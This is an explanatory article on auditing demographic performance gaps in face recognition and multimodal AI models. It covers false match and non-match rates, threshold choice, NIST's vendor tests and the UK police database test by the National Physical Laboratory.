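# Auditing demographic performance gaps in multimodal models with face recognition audit methods

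## How a face comparison becomes an error rate, and what a multimodal model outputs

A demographic audit measures whether an AI system makes more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. Face recognition software has been audited for longer, and more strictly, than almost any other use of AI. Auditors count two kinds of error separately, apply the same decision rule to everyone and report results for each group. Multimodal models, which are AI models that take images as well as text, now process many of the same kinds of photograph. Some sort pictures of people into categories, others answer questions about a face or an X-ray, and researchers have used a few to match faces. Whether the auditors' methods work on these newer systems depends on each system's inputs and outputs.

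### From two photographs to a decision

A face matcher first finds the face in each photograph. A neural network then turns each face into a vector, a list of numbers that carries information about the person's identity. Developers train the network on photographs labelled by identity, but Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that the finished software has no built-in representation of any particular person. It usually works on people whose photographs were not in the training data. To compare two faces, the system computes a similarity score from their vectors and declares a match if the score is at or above a threshold.

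Similarity scores have no natural unit. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives the results of four commercial algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two recent algorithms scored the pair at 6803.72 and 0.4118, and both scores were strong matches. A 2014 algorithm gave 0.562, which is higher than 0.4118, but failed to match him. Interpreting a score requires comparing it with the scores that the same algorithm gives to other pairs, and in particular knowing how often two strangers score that high. For the two recent algorithms, this happened less than once in two million comparisons. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against treating similarity scores as probabilities, so a score of 0.41 should not be read as a 41 percent chance of a match.

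To measure errors, an auditor needs pairs of photographs with a known answer. A genuine pair shows the same person twice, and an impostor pair shows two different people. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs that the system wrongly declares a match, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs that it wrongly declares different people. For a threshold *T*:

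$$\mathrm{FMR}(T)=\frac{\text{impostor pairs scoring at or above }T}{\text{all impostor pairs}}$$

$$\mathrm{FNMR}(T)=\frac{\text{genuine pairs scoring below }T}{\text{all genuine pairs}}$$

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate (FMR) and raises the false non-match rate (FNMR). The value at which the two rates are equal is the equal error rate (EER). It gives a single number for ranking systems, but operators seldom want to run a system at that threshold. They usually choose a low target FMR and set the threshold at the score that only that fraction of impostor pairs reaches. The table in NIST's *FRTE Demographics* uses a threshold for each algorithm that gives an overall FMR of 0.00003, or three false matches in 100,000 impostor comparisons.

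The two rates need separate columns because the errors they measure cause different harms. An owner whose phone fails to recognise them can try again, but if the phone accepts a stranger, the owner has lost its protection and may not find out.

Both rates also depend on how the auditor pairs impostors and how they score photographs from which the software cannot extract a face. Random pairing produces many easy comparisons, such as a young man with an old woman, and Grother and colleagues show that it understates the false match rates that would occur in practice. NIST therefore pairs people of the same sex and of similar age and origin. When the software cannot extract a face from a photograph, Grother and colleagues give every comparison involving that photograph a score of zero. A failed genuine pair then counts as a false non-match and a failed impostor pair as a correct rejection, which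 raises FNMR and lowers FMR.

### One comparison or many

Verification compares one photograph with one other, as when a border gate checks a traveller against a passport. Identification searches a whole database for a match to one photograph. Its counterpart to the false match rate is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a candidate at or above the threshold.

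Most search algorithms, according to NIST, simply compare the photograph with each of the *N* entries in turn. The search then stays clean only if all *N* comparisons do:

$$\mathrm{FPIR}=1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^N\approx N\times\mathrm{FMR}$$

The approximation holds while *N* × FMR is small. NIST gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against a list of 500 known cheats at an FMR of one in a million. One innocent visitor in 2,000 will set off an alarm, so if 10,000 people walk in each day, the staff will have five false alarms to investigate. If the visitors and the cheats all came from a group with an FMR ten times higher, there would be about fifty. A sizeable minority of search algorithms do not work by separate comparisons, and for some of them FPIR hardly changes as the database grows. The formula is wrong for those, so an auditor has to run actual searches.

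Some searches use no threshold. A police system, for example, may return the fifty most similar faces for a human to review, whatever their scores. A search for someone who isn't in the database still returns fifty candidates, all wrong, so FPIR is 100 percent for every group. FPIR therefore can't reveal a demographic gap in the software's false positives, and the reviewer has to reject the wrong candidates.

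### Two groups and one threshold

Suppose an auditor tests a matcher on 100,000 impostor pairs and 10,000 genuine pairs from each of two groups, A and B. Both impostor and genuine pairs score 10 points higher in group B than in group A.

| Threshold | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | FNMR, group A | FNMR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 70 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 4% | 2% |
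| 80 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 8% | 4% |

When an operator sets the threshold at 70, the matcher makes 10 false matches among group A's impostor pairs and 100 among group B's. It also rejects 4 percent of genuine pairs in group A and 2 percent in group B. If the matcher unlocks phones, group B's phones are more convenient than group A's but much less secure. With the groups mixed equally, the overall FMR is 0.055 percent, which is not the rate for either group.

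Suppose the auditor instead chooses a separate threshold for each group so that both have an FMR of 0.01 percent. Group A stays at 70 and group B moves to 80. Both groups now have an FNMR of 4 percent, and the tenfold gap no longer appears in the results. Comparing equal error rates also hides the gap, because both groups have a rate of 1 percent, group A at a threshold of 50 and group B at 60. The matcher has not improved, and people in group B will still be compared at a threshold of 70, because NIST notes that a deployed system usually cannot adjust to the person in the photograph.

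The problem gets worse if only group B's impostor scores run 10 points higher and genuine scores are the same in both groups. At the shared threshold of 70, both groups have an FNMR of 4 percent and differ only in false matches. With separate thresholds, group B's threshold again moves to 80, where its FNMR is 8 percent. The auditor would then report equal false match rates and a twofold gap in false non-match rates, which is smaller than the false match gap at the shared threshold and is in the wrong type of error.

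Real matchers show such shifts. On three sets of photographs, *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) found that the threshold giving men an FMR of 1 in 100,000 was almost the same as the one giving women 1 in 10,000. A single threshold set there would give women about ten times the FMR of men. On a fourth set, of uncontrolled photographs, the thresholds were closer together. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) compared African-American and Caucasian photographs on four matchers. Its results were close to the invented table, with generally higher FMR and lower FNMR for the African-American group. It warns against comparing groups by ROC curves, which plot the true match rate (1 − FNMR) against FMR across all thresholds. These curves normally don't show the thresholds, and the African-American curve could be above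 or below the Caucasian one with the same underlying difference in false matches.

Some gaps remain visible even when each group has its own threshold. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) presents score distributions from the matcher ArcFace in which women's impostor scores are higher than men's and their genuine scores are lower, in each of the Caucasian, African-American and Asian groups. Because the two distributions are closer together for women, women get more errors of both kinds, and a separate threshold for women cannot undo that. Separate thresholds do hide a shift of all of a group's scores by the same amount, which is the kind of difference that causes false matches at a fixed threshold.

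In a database search, a group with a higher FMR can get false candidates more often even if fewer of its members are enrolled. NIST gives a simplified example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men enrolled, an FMR of 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and no false matches between women and men. A search for a woman who is not enrolled returns a false candidate about 18 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for a man who is not enrolled.

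### What comes out of a multimodal model

Multimodal models fall into two broad types. An image-text embedding model turns images and captions into vectors and scores how well an image and a caption match. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. A multimodal language model takes images and text and answers in words, like the models behind today's chat assistants. Together, the two types produce three kinds of output, which differ in whether they include a score to which an auditor can apply a threshold.

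CLIP's image-text similarity score is the nearest thing to a face matcher's score. One network encodes the image, another encodes the caption, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. An auditor can certainly set a threshold on it. Suppose that a program attaches the label "doctor" to every photograph that scores at least 0.25 against the caption "a photo of a doctor". The auditor can then count, group by group, how many doctors miss the label and how many other people receive it. But one side of the comparison is now a sentence that somebody wrote. A different wording moves all the scores, perhaps by different amounts for different groups, so the threshold belongs to the caption as much as to the model. (CLIP can also compare two image vectors with each other, which makes it a crude face matcher.)

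In practice users of CLIP more often write a list of captions and take the one that fits best. This leads to the second sort of output, a probability over listed answers. The usual formula, the softmax, turns the scaled scores *s* into shares that add up to one:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a photograph has a cosine of 0.25 with "doctor" and 0.24 with "nurse". CLIP multiplies these values by roughly 100 before applying the formula, which gives 73 percent for "doctor" and 27 percent for "nurse". If the user adds "surgeon", also with a cosine of 0.25, "doctor" drops to 42 percent. The photograph's cosine with "doctor" has not changed, but a threshold of 50 percent would now give the opposite decision. An auditor can therefore apply a threshold to these percentages, but only for a fixed list of answers. With two answers, picking the likelier one is the same as using a threshold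 of 50 percent. With a longer list and no minimum score, the model always returns an answer, much like the police search that always returns fifty faces.

Multimodal language models can also produce probabilities over listed answers. Before writing each word or part of a word, the model computes a probability for every option it might write next. An auditor with access to these probabilities can take the ones for "yes" and "no", rescale them to add up to one, and use the "yes" share as a score. Not every commercial service releases these probabilities.

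A plain free-text answer does not include a score, so the auditor has no threshold to adjust. If a model answers "yes" or "no" for each pair of faces, the auditor can still compute one FMR and one FNMR for each group, but cannot measure the gap at a stricter setting. The model's training and the wording of the question set the operating point without anyone choosing it.

One way around this is to ask the model for a number. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked nine multimodal language models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two faces were to belong to the same person. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and moved a threshold through that range in steps of 0.005, as a face recognition auditor would. The scores were much coarser than a face matcher's. One model gave only two different scores, and the researchers dropped it. Two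 of the other eight had no threshold that brought FMR down to 1 percent on IJB-C, a standard collection of face photographs and video frames.

Öztürk and colleagues sampled 10,000 comparisons and obtained usable scores for between 7,200 and 9,990 of them, depending on the model. A missing score, whether from a refusal, a processing failure or an unreadable reply, corresponds to a matcher's failure to extract a face from a photograph. NIST's zero-score rule would count every unscored genuine pair as an error in the FNMR. If an auditor excludes unscored pairs instead, they don't count as errors for any group, even if most of them come from one group.

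Once there are scores, the same lesson about thresholds applies. Öztürk and colleagues found that at a single threshold, the false match rates of the model Ovis1.5 on IJB-C differed by more than 14 percentage points across four ethnic groups. The groups looked nearly alike when each had its own threshold, with EERs between 30.4 and 32.7 percent.

Most tasks that people give to multimodal models involve a single photograph, with no second one for comparison. Grother and colleagues stress the same distinction in face software, where recognition compares two samples and classification makes a single judgement about one, such as a person's sex or mood. They object that two widely cited studies of gender classifiers were treated as evidence about face recognition, which neither had tested. An auditor can still count a classifier's false positives and false negatives if there is a true answer to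 check against. A question such as whether a stranger looks trustworthy has no true answer, so if the model's replies differ between groups, the auditor can report a difference in treatment but not a difference in error rates.

A face recognition audit uses a pair of photographs, a score, a true answer and a group label, which is the race, ethnicity, sex or age category that the test set assigns to each person. An audit of a multimodal model may have all of these or hardly any, so the auditor needs to know which parts of the audit require each one and what happens when one is missing.

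## NIST's tests of commercial face recognition algorithms

Most of the rules that auditors now apply to face matchers come from one NIST study. In December 2019, Grother and colleagues published tests of 189 algorithms, most of them commercial, from 99 developers. The tests used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people and covered both verification and database searches. The earlier studies they review covered only verification, included between 363 and about 13,000 people, and usually tested no more than four algorithms.

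The photographs came from four existing US government collections: police mugshots, portraits from immigration benefit applications, visa photographs, and photographs of travellers at border crossings. The mugshots had race labels, but the other collections recorded only country of birth, which NIST used as a rough stand-in for race. Most of the mugshots, application portraits and visa photographs met official portrait standards. The border photographs did not, because officers take them quickly and often against a bright background. NIST ran the developers' software as submitted, without retraining it, which is how most customers use a face matcher.

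### Who got more errors

False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

In the largest experiment, NIST compared 442,019 application portraits with 441,517 portraits of other people from the same 24 countries. It ran 126 verification algorithms on the resulting 195 billion impostor pairs. For each algorithm, NIST used a single threshold, chosen on mugshots to give a false match rate (FMR) of 3 in 100,000. FMR was usually highest for people born in East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Women typically had two to five times the FMR of men. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest FMR.

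The table compares an algorithm from Imperial College London with one from the Chinese company Yitu. It shows how many false matches each made per 100,000 comparisons between different men aged 35 to 50 from the same country. NIST plots these rates as logarithms, which are converted here.

| Country of birth | Imperial | Yitu |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| India | 26 | 4.5 |
| Nigeria | 47 | 11 |
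| China | 100 | 3.0 |
| Somalia | 680 | 250 |

With the Imperial algorithm, the false match rate (FMR) was about 200 times higher for Somali men than for Polish men. Grother and colleagues liken a hundredfold increase to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one. They at first suspected that the Somali result came from mislabelled photographs or too small a sample, but it rested on 1.7 million comparisons. FMR was also high between Somali and Ethiopian faces, and those matches were unlikely to come from one person having two identity records. Headscarves might explain some of the false matches among Somali women, but Somali men almost never wore head coverings.

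Yitu's algorithm falsely matched Chinese men about as rarely as Polish men. Several other Chinese algorithms also had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces, so high rates for East Asians are not inevitable. The most likely reason is training data. Yitu said in 2017 that its data included around a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. But algorithms from Sensetime and Deepglint, which are also Chinese, still had raised rates across East Asia, so being developed in China did not guarantee low rates. The few algorithms from South Asian developers did not do better on South Asian faces.

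FMR also varied with age. Using visa photographs, NIST set the Imperial algorithm's threshold to give an FMR of 1 in 10,000 across random pairs. At that threshold, the FMR for pairs of children aged four or under was about 1 in 100. FMR was also raised for the oldest adults and was lowest for the middle-aged.

Database searches mostly had the same gaps as verification, but for some search algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC, NIST could not detect any difference in false positives between groups. A search algorithm can use the other faces in the database to adjust its scores, while a verification algorithm has only the two photographs.

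False non-matches depended much more on photograph quality than false matches did. In mugshots, which police take with a standard set-up designed for both dark and light skin, the false non-match rate (FNMR) was lowest for black people and highest for Asian people and American Indians. This ranking might instead reflect longer gaps between some groups' photographs, which NIST had not yet checked. When the algorithms compared application portraits with border photographs, FNMR was generally highest for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. Bright backgrounds at the border often left dark-skinned travellers underexposed. When both photographs were good portraits, false non-matches were so rare that NIST had trouble measuring any difference between groups.

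Better photography therefore reduces false non-matches and the gaps in them, but the large false match gaps appeared in good portraits. On the border photographs, FNMR ranged from about 0.1 percent to more than 10 percent depending on the algorithm, and a threefold gap affects many more people at the upper end of that range.

Grother and colleagues did not try to explain these gaps, and they used no photographs from the internet or surveillance cameras. They also did not average results across algorithms, since an operator normally runs one algorithm and needs to know how that one behaves.

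### Both errors at one threshold

Most reports on demographic gaps at the time covered only false negatives, which can be misleading. On mugshots, the Imperial algorithm rejected 0.36 percent of genuine pairs of black women and 0.77 percent of genuine pairs of white women, so it worked better for black women by that measure. But at the same threshold it made more false matches between black women, about 2.5 per 100,000 comparisons, compared with at most about one per 100,000 between white women. American Indian women had high rates of both errors, with 1.7 percent of genuine pairs rejected and about 50 false matches per 100,000 comparisons.

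False positives and false negatives do different amounts of harm in different uses. If impostors almost never try to enter a building, the false non-match rate may be the only error rate that matters. When a border agency searches for people it has deported, a false negative lets one of them through, and a false positive stops an innocent visitor. False positives can also get people thrown out of shops. NIST cites the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission. An auditor who reports only one error rate leaves the harms from the other error unmeasured.

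The groups' error rates also have to be measured at the same threshold. As in the worked example with groups A and B, giving each group its own threshold can hide a tenfold gap in false matches. Grother and colleagues dismiss a study by El Khiyari and a co-author partly for this reason. The study reported that verification worked better for men, the elderly and white people, but it measured FNMR at a fixed FMR, which hid any differences in FMR. It also didn't disclose how it had paired the impostors, and its algorithms were poor, with an FNMR of at least 6 percent even at an FMR of 1 percent.

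For its 2019 database searches, NIST chose thresholds that gave white men a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.3, 3 or 30 percent, and called the choice of white men arbitrary. Using another reference group would have changed the thresholds, but the gaps would still have been visible because the same threshold would have applied to every group.

The type of photograph used to set a threshold can matter more than the reference group. For a few algorithms, including one from Sensetime, the thresholds that NIST had set on mugshots gave high false match rates for nearly every group on application portraits, even though both collections consisted of well-lit, mostly high-quality portraits. An operator who reused a mugshot threshold on application portraits would have had a much less secure system without knowing it. False match rates also still differed between countries, on top of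 the general increase. An auditor should therefore set the threshold on photographs like the ones the system will process, and keep it the same for every group.

### Impostors who look alike

NIST pairs impostors by sex, age group and region of birth partly because somebody who wants to travel on a stolen passport will choose one from a person who looks similar. Grother and colleagues think that random pairing was carried over from fingerprint testing, where testers assumed that the relevant details of a print had little to do with ancestry. That assumption doesn't hold for faces. In a test for the US Department of Homeland Security, pairing people by age, sex and race gave false match rates about 100 times higher than random pairing did.

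Random pairing also hides gaps between groups. The Imperial algorithm falsely matched about 680 in 100,000 pairs of Somali men, but only about one in a million pairs of a Somali man and a Polish man. If a tester compared each Somali man equally often with men from all 24 countries, the false match rate for Somali men would be about 36 in 100,000, based on NIST's figures for each pair of countries. That is roughly a nineteenth of the rate among Somali men alone, with no change to the software. The dilution is worst for groups that make up a small share of the test set, because more of their comparisons are easy ones with people from elsewhere.

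If a tester uses same-group pairs to set the threshold as well as to measure errors, the threshold rises because more of the impostor scores are high, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) rises with it. The same false match rate (FMR), such as 1 in 100,000, can therefore represent quite different levels of security depending on whether the test used random pairs or same-group pairs.

### Score gaps that change no decision

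Some groups get higher similarity scores than others without getting more errors. Grother and colleagues borrow two terms from researchers working with the Department of Homeland Security. A difference between groups in the distribution of scores is "differential performance". If it leads to different rates of wrong decisions, it becomes a "differential outcome". Suppose that strangers in group A typically score 20 and strangers in group B typically score 30, but no pair of strangers in either group scores above 60. A threshold of 70 produces no false matches in either group, so the difference in scores has no consequences, but a threshold of 55 might produce more false matches in one group than in the other.

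Two groups can have the same median impostor score but very different false match rates (FMRs), because an FMR of 3 in 100,000 depends on the three highest scores among 100,000 impostor pairs. One annex to the 2019 study, NIST (2019), charts the median scores of wrong candidates for Asian, black and white men and women in searches of up to 12 million people. These charts show which algorithms score groups differently, but an auditor has to apply a threshold to find out whether any group is worse off.

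Grother and colleagues call gaps in the algorithm's false positives "immaterial" for police searches that always return a fixed number of candidates. The human reviewers' responses to those candidates matter instead. Studies have found that many reviewers are poor at matching faces, and that their accuracy depends on their own race and sex as well as those of the person in the photograph. NIST tested no reviewers, so its conclusion covers only the software, and a department that relies on such lists would need to test its staff separately.

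False negatives still matter in these searches, because the reviewer can't find the person in the photograph if that person is in the database but not on the list. An auditor can measure how often that happens to each group without using a threshold.

### Recognising a person and classifying a face

*Gender Shades* (2018) is one of the two studies of gender classifiers that many people mistook for evidence about face recognition. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that guessed a person's gender from one photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each person by gender and skin type, and compared the four combinations. The programs' highest error rates were 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. An average over everyone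 would have hidden most of that difference. Reporting results for combinations such as darker-skinned women also works well in other audits.

Grother and colleagues accept that the *Gender Shades* results justified criticism of gender classifiers, but not of face matchers. The results for the two kinds of software differ in direction as well as in size. Darker-skinned women had the most errors in *Gender Shades*, but black people had the lowest false non-match rate (FNMR) in NIST's mugshots. The classifier results would therefore have been a poor guide to whom matchers most often failed to recognise in the mugshots. They also gave no reason to look for false matches, which had higher rates for black women than for white women, because a gender classifier makes no error that corresponds to a false match between two strangers.

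Grother and colleagues overstate the contrast with *Gender Shades* when they compare the sizes of the errors. They note that FNMR in the mugshots was generally below 1 percent, far below the 35 percent error rate in *Gender Shades*. But random guessing would get gender right half the time, so the two percentages do not measure similar kinds of failure. The comparison also leaves out false matches, where the matchers' demographic gaps were largest.

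NIST has since divided its testing programme along these lines. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) now covers identity verification, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers software that analyses images, including software that estimates age.

That division works for commercial face software because a product usually does one job or the other, but a multimodal model does both. A user can show a chat assistant one photograph and ask how old the person is, then add a second and ask whether it shows the same person. An auditor therefore has to test each task separately, because a small gap in how well a model guesses people's gender doesn't show how often it confuses two women of the same age and origin.

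A multimodal language model may also mix the two tasks in a single answer. Asked whether two photographs show the same person, it might describe each face and compare the descriptions. It would then easily tell a young man from an old woman, but it might well match two different women in their thirties with similar hair. Impostor pairs drawn from the same demographic group would reveal this problem, which random impostor pairs would mostly hide.

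### The gaps since 2019

NIST has kept testing verification algorithms as developers submit them. Its false match results, updated in March 2025, cover 50 groups, one for each combination of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. With each algorithm's overall false match rate (FMR) set at 3 in 100,000, the table lists the lowest and highest group FMRs and the ratio between them.

Other columns compare East Africa, East Asia and South Asia with Eastern Europe, women with men, and people over 65 with people aged 20 to 35. Each comparison averages over the same other characteristics on both sides. The East African figure, for example, gives equal weight to each combination of age and sex, so an unusually old sample of East African travellers would not distort it. But an average can hide a very high rate for one combination, such as older East African women, which readers can see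 only in the column for the worst group.

The false non-match table uses different photographs from the false match table and a stricter threshold. It compares airport entry pictures with good portraits, groups people only by region of birth, and sets the threshold for an overall FMR of 1 in 100,000. In 2019, NIST advised reporting both rates for each group at the threshold in use. Its summary tables do not do that, so combining a figure from each does not show how an algorithm would perform in a single installation.

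Slides that NIST updated in December 2025 give examples of how much algorithms now differ in database searches. With one algorithm, a search for an East Asian woman who was not in the database was about 200 times as likely to produce a false candidate as a search for an Eastern European woman. With another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times the rate for Eastern European women. With a third, rates were no more than three times the rate for Eastern European women.

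These ratios partly reflect who was in the database. It held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and only 10,675 West African women, and a search is more likely to produce a false match when more similar people are enrolled. Dividing the ratios by the relative numbers of women gives a rough correction, assuming that the algorithm compares the photograph with each entry separately, that false matches occur mostly within a group, and that the rates are low. This reduces the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold per comparison and raises the 19-fold gap to about 50-fold. On this estimate, the two gaps are similar in size, and the database's makeup exaggerated the first and greatly understated the second. The estimate is good only to an order of magnitude because it ignores differences in how many photographs each woman had.

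*NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported in August that the leading algorithms' results on established verification benchmarks were converging, and that competition was moving towards demographics, difficult photographs and performance in real use. By late September the leaders had changed again, but demographic disparities persisted, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

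An algorithm can become more accurate without narrowing the false match gap between groups. When NIST compares algorithms at the same overall FMR, the better algorithm is the one with the lower FNMR, even if its false matches are concentrated in one group. With two groups of equal size, an overall FMR of 3 in 100,000 could mean 3 in each group, or 0.1 in one and 5.9 in the other. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that developers' main incentive in NIST's tests was to reduce false negatives overall. They planned to start reporting results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates.

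Operators can reduce false matches without waiting for developers. One remedy that Grother and colleagues suggest is to raise the match threshold for everyone, which lowers the false match rate for every group, including the worst affected. This also causes more false non-matches, but an accurate algorithm with good photographs produces few enough of them for the increase to be acceptable.

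## The UK police database test and the choice of threshold

In 2024 a government-commissioned test found large demographic gaps in the face search on the British police's national database, and police chiefs ordered a higher match threshold for everyone to shrink them. The lower threshold was restored the following month, after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The test reports false positives and false negatives for each group at five thresholds, so it shows what raising the threshold could and could not fix.

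The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, the photographs that police take of people they have detained. Officers with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera, can search these images and review the possible matches. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, buys the search software from Cognitec and asked the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute, to test it. Officers run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test.

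### How the laboratory ran the test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports face recognition searches for 401 volunteers. The adults came from agencies for actors and extras, and the under-18s came from the police cadets. The volunteers stated their own ethnicity. Their photographs included custody-style portraits, phone and camera pictures taken indoors and outdoors, and selfies.

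The laboratory added one portrait of each volunteer to a database of about 180,000 real custody images, split evenly between Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's portrait was in the database, so a correct match was possible. In another 3,914 searches, the laboratory left that portrait out, so any match was false.

The searches that have a correct match determine the true positive identification rate (TPIR), which is the share that return the right person, and the other searches determine FPIR. The software could not process one photograph, so the laboratory counted that search as returning nobody, which has the same effect as NIST's zero-score rule.

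With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. FPIR is informative only with a threshold, so the laboratory measured both rates at five thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9, three of which are in the table. The demographic groups are those of the person searched for. The right person counts as found if they are one of the top two candidates.

| Person searched for | TPIR at 0.9 | TPIR at 0.8 | TPIR at 0.7 | FPIR at 0.9 | FPIR at 0.8 | FPIR at 0.7 |
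|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 32.6% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

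### How the gap moves with the threshold

At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives, so the whole gap was in missed identifications. The algorithm missed the right person in 17 percent of searches for Black men and 1 percent of searches for Asian men. At 0.8 those figures fell to 1.1 and 0.4 percent, and the larger gap was in false positives. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04 percent for white subjects, 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects.

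The worst-affected group also changed with the threshold. Black men had the most misses at a threshold of 0.9, but at 0.8 their FPIR was 0.4 percent, compared with 9.9 percent for Black women, so the combined figure of 5.5 percent for Black subjects describes neither group well.

These reversals occur because the groups' scores are distributed differently. The right person scored between 0.8 and 0.9 in about 16 percent of searches for Black men, compared with under 1 percent for Asian men. The highest-scoring stranger fell in the same range in about 10 percent of searches for Black women, but almost never in searches for white people. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore removes misses that mostly affected Black men and adds false positives in searches for Black women and for Asian people.

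A threshold of 0.85 left smaller gaps in both correct identifications and false positives. The algorithm found 95.3 percent of Black men, and FPIR for Black women was 1.2 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raised FPIR to 51.0 percent for Black subjects and 11.6 percent for white subjects. Between thresholds of 0.8 and 0.7, the difference between the two groups grew from about 5 percentage points to 39, while the ratio fell from more than 100 to about 4, so whether the gap widened depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio.

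An auditor who tested only at a threshold of 0.9 would have reported that the algorithm produced no false positives but often failed to find Black men. At 0.8, the same auditor would have reported that it found nearly everybody but often produced false matches for Black women. Both reports would be accurate, but a police force could learn little from either about a system running at a different threshold.

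Some of the figures are based on very few people. Journalists have reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women, based on rates of 9.9 and 0.1 percent at a threshold of 0.8. But the standard error, a measure of chance variation, is as large as the white women's rate itself, as happens when a single volunteer accounts for all of a group's false positives. The laboratory's statistical tests leave little doubt that white subjects had fewer false positives than Asian and Black subjects, but another sample of volunteers might easily have given a ratio of thirty or several hundred.

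The laboratory defines a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant, but a small test makes real differences harder to tell from chance. At a threshold of 0.85, the gaps in FPIR were not statistically significant, but the sample had only 60 Black women, so the difference between their rate of 1.2 percent and the 0.0 percent for white women could still be real. The laboratory partly avoided this problem by comparing FPIR at 0.8, where there were enough errors for a comparison.

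The percentages also don't carry over directly to police work. The test photographs were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and many CCTV stills are much worse. The real database is also about a hundred times larger, so by the *N* × FMR rule the overall FPIR of 0.2 percent at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 20 percent. This estimate is rough because the rule does not hold for every search algorithm and the real database may have a different mix of people. But it shows why zero false positives at 0.9 in the test can't guarantee zero in practice.

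### Who bears a false positive

A false match in these police searches affects somebody whose custody image is in the database, who may then become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. The person in the search photograph is unknown and may never learn about the search. When a phone or a border gate makes a mistake, by contrast, it usually affects the person using it.

A missed identification has little effect on the person in the photograph, since police carry on as if that person were not in the database. It harms the investigation and any victim of the crime. But in searches for missing or dead people, which the Home Office also mentions, a miss can leave the person unidentified, so the low TPIR for Black men at the 0.9 threshold would matter to them and their families.

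FPIR for each group of people searched for is therefore an indirect measure of who is harmed, but it is still informative because most false candidates belong to the same group as the person searched for. The National Physical Laboratory also counted who appeared on the candidate lists to measure the harm more directly.

With searches divided evenly between the six groups and no threshold, the laboratory found that Black women made up 20 percent of the false top candidates and white men 13 percent. Equal shares would be about 17 percent each. Candidate lists of this kind can therefore over-represent some groups, if only mildly in this case, although Grother and colleagues had called false positive gaps immaterial for them.

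A threshold of 0.7 made the imbalance much worse, with Black women making up 37 percent of the false top candidates and white men 4 percent. But only 34 percent of the searches returned anybody at that threshold. It reduced false top candidates for every group, though least for Black women. In 1,000 searches, the number with a Black woman wrongly at the top would fall from about 200 to about 126, and the number with a white man wrongly at the top would fall from about 130 to about 14.

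Police search for some groups more often than others, so the laboratory recalculated the candidate shares using arrest figures for England and Wales. The table gives each group's share of those arrests and its share of the false top candidates at a threshold of 0.7.

| Group | Share of arrests | False top candidates, searches divided evenly | False top candidates, searches divided like arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
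| Asian women | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 37% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 8% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 4% | 29% |

The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can matter more than algorithmic bias. A person's risk of a false match depends on both how many searches are for people like them and how often those searches go wrong. The test database held about the same number of images from each group, so each group's share of false matches also shows the relative risk for each image. A Black woman's image was about nine times as likely as a white man's to come up falsely as the top candidate when searches were divided evenly among the groups. When searches were instead divided in proportion to arrests, a white man's image was about three times as likely as a Black woman's to do so.

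The algorithm still has a higher error rate for Asian men than for white men. In the arrest-based mix, there are nearly ten times as many searches for white men, yet the two groups have almost the same share of false candidates. If police began searching for Asian men more often, the higher error rate would multiply the effect of the extra searches. Arrest figures only approximate whom police search for, so an auditor would need the search records to calculate the real risks.

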